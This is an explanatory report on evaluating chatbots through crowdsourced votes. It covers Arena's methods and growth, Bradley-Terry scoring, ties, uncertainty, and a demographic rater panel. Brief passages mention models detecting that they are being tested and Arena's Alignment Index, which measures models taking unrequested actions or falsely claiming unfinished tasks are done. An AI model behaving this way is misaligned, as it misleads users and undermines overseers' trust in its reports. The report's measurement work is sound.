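# Evaluating chatbots with crowdsourced user ratings: who the raters are, what they can judge, and how to read the results

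## What user ratings of chatbots are and what they measure

A user rating is an ordinary person's judgement of a chatbot's answer. It may be a vote for one of two answers, a score in a survey, or a thumbs up or down on a reply. Companies and researchers collect these ratings in very large numbers to rank chatbots and to decide how to train new ones. Anyone who gives such a rating is a rater, paid or unpaid.

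The best-known collector of user ratings is Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees two replies side by side, and picks one or presses a button for a tie or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. One prompt, two answers and one vote make a battle. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' own account of the site, includes a visitor's request for a list of things to do with a girlfriend in Lille, along with two replies. GPT-4 gave fifteen numbered suggestions, among them the fine arts museum, a boat trip and a small zoo. Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, suggested the Christmas market, the shops and dinner at a Michelin-starred restaurant, which it named. Chiang and colleagues thought the two replies equally helpful, so a tie would have been a fair verdict.

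Arena's ranking excludes votes cast after the chatbots' names appear, according to its *FAQ*. Arena combines the remaining votes using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each chatbot a single strength score.

### Why ask people at all

Most tests of language models come with an answer key. The tester runs the model on a fixed set of questions, compares its replies with the key and reports the percentage correct. Such a test costs little to run, and anyone can repeat it. Another prompt in the paper would suit this kind of test well. It asks which film came out first, *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu*. Both models correctly chose *The Mask of Fu Manchu*, which came out in 1932. *Blind Shaft* came out in 2003, so the replies can be marked from the release dates without asking for anyone's opinion.

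The Lille request has no answer key. Chiang and colleagues' main complaint about fixed tests is that the questions are closed, while people use chatbots for open-ended requests, and that nobody can establish a definitive right answer for many complex tasks. They also worry about contamination. Developers train models on most of what is on the internet, including test questions, so a high score may reflect memory. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, gave this reason first when it explained why another evaluation was needed. More recently, Arena argued in an October 2026 announcement that fixed tests fail once models can detect that they are being tested. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, quotes the announcement.

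These arguments do not all support the same remedy. Contamination is a reason to use fresh questions, but fresh questions can still have answer keys, as in the tests built from weekly programming contests that Chiang and colleagues cite. The reason to ask people is that some questions have no answer key, and a vote is a poor substitute for a key when one exists.

### Three ways of collecting ratings

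An open arena accepts ratings from anyone who visits. In a recruited panel, the evaluator selects the raters, usually pays them, and can ask them for any relevant information about themselves. In-product feedback comes from people using a chatbot for their own purposes, who click thumbs up or thumbs down, file a complaint, or reword a question because the answer was no good.

| | Open arena | Recruited panel | In-product feedback |
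|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Volunteers who visit the site | People the evaluator picks | Users of the product |
| Who writes the prompt | The visitor | The evaluator, or the panellist under instructions | The user, for a real need |
| What the evaluator knows about the rater | Very little | Age, politics, occupation and whatever else the evaluator asks | Usage history, seldom background |
| Cost | No wages, but the site must supply free models | Wages, which are high for specialists | Little beyond running the product |
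| Main weakness | Visitors select themselves | Few people, often judging questions they would never have asked | Most of the evidence comes from users who chose to react |

The differences in cost are large. *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, by the investment research firm Sacra, contrasts Arena's unpaid voters with the doctors, lawyers and PhDs whom the recruiting company Mercor supplies to laboratories at $60 to $200 an hour. The number of raters also differs. According to Chiang and colleagues, 143 people produced the 338,704 conversations in a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, an average of more than two thousand each. Arena's first 243,329 conversations came from about 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. One careless or eccentric panellist can therefore affect a dataset like Anthropic's far more than any single visitor could affect Arena's.

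User ratings of chatbots depend partly on what the users ask. Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts by topic, drew 30 from each of several topics, and compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on them. They used another model, GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, to keep visitors' votes out of the comparison. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations. An evaluation would therefore show a much larger gap between the two models if its raters mostly asked for help programming games than if they mostly asked for film recommendations.

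### Liked, useful, true

A vote for one of the Lille lists records that a visitor preferred it to the other list at that moment. People who read rankings tend to infer more than that from a vote, and they interpret it in at least three ways.

The modest interpretation of a vote is that the visitor liked the answer, perhaps because it had a pleasant tone or listed fifteen items where the other answer listed fewer. A vote is good evidence of this almost by definition, but it only compares two answers, so a dull list can win if the other one is worse.

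A vote doesn't always show whether the answer helped the visitor. The couple would have to go to Lille to find out, but they vote before they leave. Sometimes visitors can tell sooner, as when one Arena visitor asked for a word-guessing game with a snowman in it. GPT-4 wrote a working program and Llama wrote a plan for one, so anyone who wanted the game could see the difference at once. But it may take months to learn whether advice on a diet or a contract was good, and visitors vote long before then.

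The second Lille list includes a restaurant described as having a Michelin star. A visitor can't tell from the screen whether the restaurant has the star, or whether it is in Lille. A rater who believes the claim is reporting perceived accuracy, which is how correct the answer seems, rather than actual accuracy, which is how correct it turns out to be when somebody checks its claims against evidence. The two can differ even when nobody is careless, because people often ask a chatbot questions when they don't know the answer.

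Preference is still worth measuring, and for a birthday poem it may be all there is to measure. But a preference ranking can be read as an accuracy ranking only if raters notice errors and vote against them, and whether they do needs separate evidence.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity, two terms from psychological testing, also apply to user ratings. A measurement is reliable if repeating it with other raters or on another day would give much the same result. It is valid if it measures what its users claim it measures. A measurement can be reliable and still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too high.

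Chiang and colleagues compared the votes of Arena's visitors with expert judgments on 160 randomly chosen battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13b and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, who judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them and were told to check the facts with a search engine. They took three to five minutes per battle. The two experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of the battles against Llama and 79.4% of those against GPT-3.5. Agreement between visitors and an individual expert ranged from 72.8% to 83.1%. Chiang and colleagues attributed the experts' disagreements mostly to prompts with no right answer, and the visitors' lower agreement with experts mostly to mistakes and overlooked factual errors. They concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

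The raw agreement percentages somewhat overstate how well visitors judged individual battles, because GPT-4-Turbo was much the stronger model and everybody mostly voted for it. Against Llama, it won 81.2% of the time with visitors and 89.4% with the first expert. Two people who voted for it at those rates, regardless of the battle, would still agree about 75% of the time, leaving ties aside. Visitors and that expert actually agreed 72.8% of the time. Agreement was higher than chance with the second expert and in the battles against GPT-3.5, in one case by about twelve points. The check therefore supports the claim that visitors as a group picked the stronger model, but gives much weaker support to the claim that a single visitor's vote matches a fact-checker's judgment.

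A ranking depends on the combined votes of all visitors, so large numbers help. Careless votes fall on both sides and largely cancel, though they shrink the margin between models. In both pairings, visitors gave GPT-4-Turbo a smaller lead than either expert did, as one would expect from a noisier group. Errors that raters share do not cancel. If most visitors mistake long answers for careful ones, collecting more votes will show more precisely which model writes longer answers.

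According to Arena's *FAQ*, the leaderboard becomes more "reliable and representative" as more people vote. More votes do make it more reliable, but they make it more representative only if the new voters make the group more like the wider population of users. In 2024, Arena's founders contradicted themselves about who the site would attract. LMSYS expected an open site to draw visitors who accurately reflect the wider population of users, while Chiang and colleagues expected mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. The second expectation seems safer for that period. About 77% of the conversations were in English, and the average one lasted 1.3 exchanges, which looks more like people trying models out than using them for extended work.

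### From student project to company

The founders were students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, when they began collecting votes in April 2023. By January 2024 they had about 240,000. The site moved to its own address in September 2024, after it had grown into what LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) described as a mature platform. In April 2025 Arena reported a total of more than three million votes. McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reported that the founders turned the project into a company that spring, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena and drew about a million visitors a month. In September 2025 the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives laboratories and other firms detailed analyses of how their models perform with its visitors. In January 2026 it shortened its name to Arena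 and reported an audience of more than five million people a month in 150 countries.

By June 2026 the total had passed 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over ten million visitors a month. The chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, gave these figures in *$100M in eight months*, a note thanking the site's users. He also reported annualized revenue of $100 million, which is the recent pace projected over a year. That revenue depends on how much evaluation customers order, and Angelopoulos has acknowledged that it is not recurring income (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar*). In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

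This growth means that nearly all of the votes are recent, so the 2024 expert check tested a crowd that was much smaller than today's and may have been quite different. It also means that the laboratories Arena ranks are now its customers, which is an obvious conflict of interest, although Angelopoulos says in an interview with Latent Space that laboratories cannot pay to have a model added to the public ranking or removed from it.

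The company has also started to measure behavior that votes miss. Alongside the October funding, it released an Alignment Index, which according to IT之家 measures whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished unfinished tasks. A user who is pleased by a false report of success has no reason to vote against it, but an index of this kind can catch it.

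Yupp, a rival to Arena, opened to the public in June 2025. It offered free access to more than 500 models and gave users credits for saying which answer they preferred, according to TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*. Yupp hoped to sell the data to laboratories, and it attracted 1.3 million users and some paying customers, but it closed in March 2026. The startup newsletter Failory says it failed because laboratories were turning to paid specialists for training feedback, and because most people tire of comparing answers and want one system that works. If the second reason is right, it matters for Arena's data too, because the visitors who keep voting are the ones who do not tire of comparing answers.

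### Who relies on the ratings

Laboratories place unreleased models on Arena under codenames to see how visitors vote before any results are public. By April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 such tests. Arena claims that its users' preferences have changed how laboratories train models and which ones they release. It has an interest in making this claim, but laboratories pay for its analyses and so are unlikely to ignore them.

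Companies choosing a chatbot for their staff or customers consult the same rankings, and so does the press. Sherwood News' *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation* told readers who want to know who is ahead and who is behind to "look no further" than the leaderboard. The ranking influences funding and the timing of launches, according to a TechCrunch summary reposted in Briefly's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*.

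These readers need different things from the same rating. A laboratory can use votes to learn which of two drafts people will enjoy, because that is what votes measure. A hospital that wants to know which model gives correct doses should take very little reassurance from a high rank, because votes don't measure that. A government agency choosing a chatbot for a public service has a further difficulty, because it must answer to everyone who will use the service, including the many people who would never visit a site for comparing models.

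## Collecting side-by-side votes and turning them into a ranking

In a ranking like Arena's, people vote on pairs of answers, and a formula then converts the votes into one score per model. The formula can correct only the voting faults that somebody has noticed, so most of the protection against faults has to come from how the side-by-side comparisons are set up.

### Running a battle

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts and judge the answers. Chiang and colleagues chose not to set questions because people are more willing to use a free service for their own purposes, and because their requests are then more varied. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of Arena votes on chatbots that search the web, calls it critical that the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, since only that person knows what the prompt was for. The drawback is that each visitor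 judges a different question, so the evaluator seldom learns whether two visitors would have voted the same way on the same answers. A recruited panel can show whether raters agree, but its members usually judge questions written by someone else.

Visitors compare two answers instead of grading each one. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that even one person's standard changes over time, based on 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only battles between models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher, and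 newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen and colleagues attribute the harsher votes to people getting used to better chatbots and expecting more. Star ratings would have fallen even though the models had not changed, whereas in a comparison the voter judges both answers by the same standard on the same day.

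Arena hides the models' names so that people can't vote based on reputation. A chatbot may still name itself in a reply, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to discard conversations that mentioned a model or its maker.

Some voters favour one side of the screen. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in March 2026 Arena started turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and found that votes in these battles favoured the answer on the left. An evaluator can guard against this by assigning sides at random. Suppose a tenth of voters always pick the left answer and the rest prefer model A to model B 60% of the time. If A always appears on the left, it wins 64% of the votes. With random sides, it wins 59%. Randomising stops the habit from helping either model, though the habit still pulls the result slightly towards an even split.

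Arena found another bias in the same votes, and randomizing which side each answer appears on cannot fix it. A model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation, perhaps because its answer fitted better with what came before. Arena added a term for each bias to its ranking formula to estimate the bias and keep it out of the scores.

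The platform also has to choose which models to compare in each vote, because developers would pick weak opponents for their own models. The simplest method is to give every pair the same chance. Chiang and colleagues instead favoured the pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. In a simulation, random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs as precisely as their method did with 4,400. For the models' overall scores, the difference was much smaller: random pairing needed 17,200 votes and their method needed 16,400. An evaluator who only wants a ranking can therefore pair models at random and need only slightly more votes.

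Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its current policy, gives public models roughly equal chances of selection, with extra battles for new and leading ones. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. Uneven vote counts can distort the ranking. A University of Michigan (2025) comparison of ranking systems found the Bradley-Terry model accurate only when each chatbot had a similar number of comparisons, and warned that a newcomer could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a chess rating system also used in e-sports, gave more consistent results on uneven data. Arena reweights the battles so that scores do not depend on how often it chose each pair, but a newcomer's score is still based on few votes.

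Visitors who see no difference can choose a tie or "both are bad" instead of having to guess or leave. They can also continue the conversation until one model does better. When a battle starts inside an ordinary chat, however, Arena discards it if the visitor skips it, so every vote it counts from these battles picks a winner.

The site shows the models' names only after the visitor votes, so the names can't affect the vote. Seeing them satisfies the visitor's curiosity, which is part of what brings people to the site. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that the same two models answer any follow-up prompts until the visitor votes, and then new models replace them.

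### When experts and users disagree

In the 2024 check on Arena's votes, visitors agreed with fact-checking experts on 73% to 83% of battles. Chiang and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a judge, and it agreed with visitors 75.6% of the time in both pairings they tested, about as often as the experts did.

Miroyan and colleagues ran a smaller check on Search Arena, in which three experts judged a sample of 100 battles. Leaving ties aside, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. With a sample of that size, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 59% to 77%. The result is still enough to show that users were not voting at random, which was the purpose of the check.

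The other 32% is harder to explain. If every battle had one right verdict, and users and experts each found it independently and equally often, 68% agreement would mean that both groups were right 80% of the time. If there were one right verdict and the experts always found it, users would be wrong in 32% of battles. But agreement would also be 68% if nobody made mistakes and users wanted something different from the experts in about a third of battles.

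Miroyan and colleagues lean towards the last explanation, and for many prompts they have a good case. Someone who asks about the history of a football club may need two sentences for a quiz or two pages for a school project, and an expert who reads only the prompt can't know which. Simple factual lookups made up 19.3% of the prompts on Search Arena. Most of the others asked for things like analysis, recommendations or guidance, where users' needs vary.

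Still, a wrong date is wrong whatever the user's purpose, and recommendations contain facts too. But Chiang and colleagues' experts disagreed with each other on 10% to 20% of battles even after checking the facts, which suggests that careful judges can legitimately disagree fairly often. Visitors and experts disagreed 5 to 10 percentage points more often than that, and this additional disagreement is more likely to reflect error. An evaluator who needs to separate error from legitimate disagreement can ask the experts to write down why they chose an answer. An expert who cites a false claim has probably found something the visitor missed, while one who cites length or tone has only reported another preference.

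### From votes to scores

If model A wins 60 of 100 decisive battles against model B, the odds of A beating B are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the odds of A beating a third model, C, equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C.

Everything else follows from that assumption. Choose any model as a reference, and let a, b and c stand for the odds that A, B and C have of beating it. The odds of A beating C must be the odds of A beating the reference, a, times the odds of the reference beating C, 1/c. So the odds are a/c, and in terms of probability:

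P(A beats C) = a / (a + c)

Each model now has one number, its strength, and the strengths of two models predict how often each will beat the other. Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model.

People find differences easier to read than ratios, so rankings use logarithms of the strengths. The chess scale multiplies the base-10 logarithm by 400, which gives:

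P(A beats C) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of C − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 1,000 points to every score would leave every prediction the same. The overall level is therefore arbitrary and has to be set by convention. Arena gave one open model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114 and placed the rest relative to it, according to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*.

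If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes and B beats C in 60 of 100, the odds in each pairing are 1.5, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀ 1.5, or about 70 points. If C is rated 1000, then B is rated 1070 and A 1141. The odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the formula predicts that A will win about 69% of the time, even though no votes have compared the two directly.

Suppose A and C do meet, and A wins only 60 of 100. No set of scores fits all three results exactly. The standard solution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed votes most probable. With these scores, each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Here A has 120 wins, B has 100 and C has 80. The gap between neighboring models shrinks from 70 points to about 47, and the formula now predicts that A will beat B 57% of the time and C 63% of the time. The actual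 result was 60% in both cases. Published scores are always a compromise like this, across thousands of pairs.

Arena originally used Elo ratings, the chess system that the 400-point scale comes from. Elo adjusts both ratings after every game, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. The latest games therefore count for more, which suits a chatbot whose version is fixed much less than a chess player who may be improving. In December 2023 Chiang and colleagues switched to fitting all the votes together and reported that the ratings became much more stable. Anyone can now run the same calculation with the ranking code LMArena released in December 2025, which came with a short script that loads about 140,000 public votes and prints the top ten models with their intervals.

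### What to do with ties

The formula doesn't account for ties, so Arena has traditionally counted a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose A wins 45 battles against B, loses 30 and ties 25. If the ties are dropped, A has won 60% and leads by 70 points. If they count as half-wins, A has 57.5% and leads by about 53 points. The gaps on two leaderboards that treat ties differently are therefore not comparable.

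It is also possible to give ties a probability of their own. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested several ways of doing this on nearly 1.4 million Arena comparisons among 129 models, of which 20.4% were ties. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge calls a tie whenever the difference between the two sides falls below some threshold. Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the square root of the two strengths multiplied together, so that the chances of a win, a loss and a tie stand in the ratio

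a : b : ν√(ab)

where ν (nu) sets how common ties are overall. Both models predict more ties as two chatbots get closer in strength, and both use a single number to describe the tendency to tie. On Arena's data their errors for ties exceeded 10%. Ameli and colleagues let each chatbot make its own contribution to the tie rate of its pairs, which reduced the errors about a hundredfold.

The leading chatbots kept their places under every method of handling ties, while those further down moved around more. A simple tie rule is therefore enough to identify the leading models, but predicting how many users will see no difference between two products requires a better one.

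Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, doubt that draws have much to do with two models being equally strong. In three Arena datasets, 30% to 40% of battles were draws. In the largest, with 106,000 battles, closely rated models drew hardly more often than others. The prompt mattered more. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts for difficulty and objectivity, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective. Leaving draws out of the rating updates made the Bradley-Terry ratings slightly better at predicting later battles, including draws, with an average relative gain of 1.1%.

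Ties also depend on how closely the models are related. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that 44% of votes between two versions of the same model were ties, against 35% between unrelated models, and that closeness in score did not explain most of the difference. The two studies suggest that people call a tie mainly because the answers are alike, which can happen on an easy question even when one model is much better. It makes little sense to count such a tie as evidence of equal ability, though doing so seems to distort the ranking only slightly. A cautious evaluator can fit the ranking with and without ties and publish the tie rate next to it.

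### How certain the scores are

If Arena repeated all its battles with other visitors from the same crowd, the scores would differ somewhat. A 95% confidence interval shows the size of this chance variation. If the battles were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true score. One way to calculate them is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws votes at random from the actual list, with repeats allowed, and refits the scores to see how much they vary. Arena now uses a direct formula, which is much faster. The version of the formula that Chiang and colleagues chose remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is not exactly right.

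The number of votes needed rises quickly as the gap between two models shrinks. A 5-point lead corresponds to winning 50.72% of decisive votes. With n votes between two near-equal models, the margin of error on the win rate is about 0.98/√n. Reducing that margin to 0.72 percentage points takes about 18,500 votes, all from direct battles between the two models.

| True lead in points | Predicted win rate | Direct decisive votes for a margin as small as the lead |
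|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 180 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 |

These are minimum figures. With 18,500 votes, a true lead of 5 points has only a 50% chance of being statistically significant, and raising that chance to 80% takes about 38,000 votes. If a third of battles end in a tie, collecting 18,500 decisive votes takes nearly 28,000 battles. Arena does not need all of these battles to be between the two models being compared, because battles against shared opponents also help to place both models on the scale.

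IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, listed two Anthropic models at the top of the text ranking in early September 2026. claude-fable-5 was first with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and claude-opus-4-6-high was second with 1505 ± 4 from 72,099 votes. A 2-point lead predicts that the first will win 50.3% of decisive votes against the second. If the two errors are roughly independent, the gap has a margin of error of about √(5² + 4²), or 6.4 points. The leader could therefore be anywhere from about 4 points behind to 8 points ahead, a win rate between 49.4% and 51.2%, so the votes do not establish which model people prefer. Even at 51.2%, a user would have to compare the models about eighty times to see the leader win once more than if they were evenly matched.

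The leader's predicted win rate against the tenth-ranked model, which had 1492 points, was only 52.2%. The third-ranked model, claude-fable-5.1-max, was a newcomer with 1504 ± 11 points from 2,906 votes. With more than nine times as many votes, claude-fable-5 had an interval a little under half as wide.

In November 2025 Arena changed how it displays this uncertainty. Each model now has a raw rank, its place in the order of scores, and a rank spread, the range of places it could plausibly hold. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is higher than its lower limit. In September, Claude-fable-5 had a lower limit of 1502 and five others in the top ten had upper limits above that, so its spread ran from first to sixth or lower. The newcomer in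 third place could have ranked anywhere from first to tenth or lower.

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule is cautious for any single pair, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the gap between the scores is larger than chance would explain. But a reader who scans a table of a hundred models makes many comparisons, and a few of the intervals will be wrong. Chiang and colleagues note that ranks strictly require wider intervals that hold for all the models at once.

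Intervals can also be too narrow if votes are not independent. Bakshi and colleagues found that the votes in Arena's 2023–24 records had 1.71 times the variance that the Bradley-Terry model predicts for independent votes. Intervals that assumed independence would have had to be about 30% wider. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the ratio was only 1.13. Intervals also don't account for possible changes in who votes.

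### A top rank that depends on two votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the model in first place. They couldn't try every combination, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ranking to confirm that the order had changed. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. Both votes recorded losses by the second-place model, GPT-4-1106-preview, to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it moved ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview into first place.

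Upsets have this much influence because the fit responds to the difference between the result and the prediction. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a defeat pulls its score down nine times as hard as a victory pushes it up. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to review the two battles, and it judged that a typical user would have voted differently in both. The voters may have clicked the wrong button or had reasons that nobody else could see.

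| Dataset | Fewest removals found that change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

This result is less alarming than it may seem, because Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. Removing two votes at random would almost never change which model came first. The finding mostly shows that the top two models were nearly level, which the confidence intervals would already suggest. Rankings based on decades of basketball results are almost as sensitive to small deletions, even though the winner of each game is not in dispute.

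Huang and colleagues think MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, may be more robust because experts judged the answers and the questions were written to separate models. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and the top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, may have been further apart in score. Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity depends on the gap between scores.

The test is most useful when a decision depends on which model ranks first. It is still useful alongside Arena's intervals, because Huang and colleagues found cases in which a model was the sole leader even after allowing for the intervals, but lost that status when they removed a small fraction of the votes. The test also identifies those votes, so an evaluator can read the conversations before announcing a winner.

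### Where one score per model goes wrong

Giving each model a single score assumes that all models can be placed on one scale, whatever people ask them. Suppose A beats B on 80% of coding prompts and on 40% of everything else. If half the prompts are about coding, A wins 60% overall and leads by 70 points, but if only a fifth are, A wins 48% and trails by 14 points, even though neither model has changed. Scores can shift in a similar way whenever a platform changes how it collects votes. In May 2026, Arena began counting battles that start inside ordinary chats. It noted that these contained longer and harder prompts and more coding, so the scores since then describe a somewhat different mix of tasks.

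The single scale also tends to underestimate how often the stronger of two models from the same family wins. In the votes that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive battles, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. On the chess scale, that is a gap of 105 points instead of the expected 73. Across the whole dataset, the logarithm of the odds between two versions of one model was 1.37 times what the scores implied, so a predicted win rate of 70% became 76%. For different sizes of model from the same generation, the multiplier was 1.26.

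The explanation goes back to a long-standing argument in the theory of choice. Two near-copies differ in only a few details, so if one is better, most people will notice the same thing and vote the same way. Unrelated models differ in many respects, and people weigh those differently. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for this, the order of the leaderboard barely changed. But a laboratory that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one should count the direct battles between the two, because the scores are least accurate for such similar models.

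The formula also rules out cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C must be at least as high as either of those win rates. Real votes can form cycles, however. For example, if three equal groups of raters rank the models ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three models the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although the votes for each pair split two to one.

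Cycles seem to be a minor problem on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues report that statistical models that allow for cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than those that don't, probably because most chatbots in the data differed a good deal in general quality. An evaluator comparing a few shortlisted chatbots of similar quality has less reason to assume that cycles are unimportant, and can check the table of direct results for them.

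The cycle in that example came entirely from differences between the raters, since each had a consistent order. The formula treats raters as interchangeable and describes what the average one would choose. An even split between two models may mean that everybody finds them about equally good, or that half the crowd picks the first model nine times out of ten and the other half picks the second just as reliably. Both crowds produce the same scores and much the same intervals, but the ranking would badly mislead a company whose customers all belong to one half. The evaluator can only tell the two situations apart by knowing something about who voted, or by collecting enough votes from each person to see a pattern.

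## Choosing raters and finding out whether their backgrounds matter

The people who run an open arena know very little about its voters. On Search Arena, where visitors compare chatbots that search the web, Miroyan and colleagues counted 11,650 users in 136 countries over seven weeks in 2025. Of the prompts, 58.3% were in English, 11.8% in Russian and 7.0% in Chinese. The "demographic information" in an appendix to their paper is only the country of each user's internet address. The United States had 18.7% of users, Russia 9.9%, Germany 5.9% and China 5.5%.

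A sample drawn from many countries can still be unrepresentative. China has about a sixth of the world's population but supplied only one user in eighteen, slightly fewer than Germany. The recorded country may also be wrong for anyone who connects through a VPN. The site required no login, so Miroyan and colleagues could not report users' ages, occupations or how they voted in elections. They warn that the data may be demographically skewed, partly because some users never vote on the chatbots' answers. Only about half of the conversations they released include such a vote.

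An evaluator who wants to know whether background matters therefore has to recruit raters and ask them about themselves.

### A paid panel of 23,404 people

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models for HUMAINE, the evaluation they report in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies. They filled quotas for 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, three political affiliations in the US, and five parties in the UK.

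Each participant picked a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed models at once. They had to complete at least three exchanges before voting, and the median conversation had six. Sending both models the same messages keeps the two conversations similar, although a follow-up question prompted by one answer may not suit the other. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, checked for one-word messages and pasted text. Participants who received three warnings had to leave, and fewer than 1.6% did.

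Participants then answered five questions by choosing either model or a tie. Four covered reasoning and task performance, communication style, the flow of the conversation, and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth was which model won overall. Petrova and colleagues chose the four specific questions after a pilot in which 514 Americans rated chatbots on 30 qualities. The pilot participants hardly distinguished between many of these qualities. For example, their ratings of effectiveness and reasoning rose and fell together so closely that there was no point in asking about them separately.

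Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, and a DeepSeek model came second. Mistral's Magistral Medium and two Grok models from xAI followed, with closely overlapping intervals. Many of the models below them were statistically indistinguishable.

Raters' preferences differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older raters in both countries.

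The tie rates varied even more, depending on the question. Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% on the overall winner. The high tie rate on safety does not show that the models were equally safe. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, often about health, sport, technology or cooking, and topics such as sport give a model few chances to behave unethically. Petrova and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants safety ratings should set up situations that test safety.

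Older raters also declared ties more often on the overall question, 12.5% of the time compared with 9.7% for the youngest. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the qualities that separate models matter less to older people. The two models may also have given more similar answers to the questions older people asked.

### How much a change of rank means

A small change in scores can move a model several places when scores are as close as those of the top ten in Arena's September 2026 ranking. The models below HUMAINE's top two were also close together, so Magistral's fall from first to fifth among Americans may reflect a small change in how often people chose it. Its first place among young Americans is more informative, because it ranked above Gemini, which led clearly overall.

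Chance also affects ranks. Each of the 22 groups contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Each comparison involved two of the 28 models, so each model had roughly 130 to 190 comparisons per group. A win rate from 160 comparisons has a margin of error of almost 8 percentage points. Petrova and colleagues fitted all the groups together, which pulls each group's scores towards the overall scores unless the group's votes clearly differ. This reduces the noise, but some must remain.

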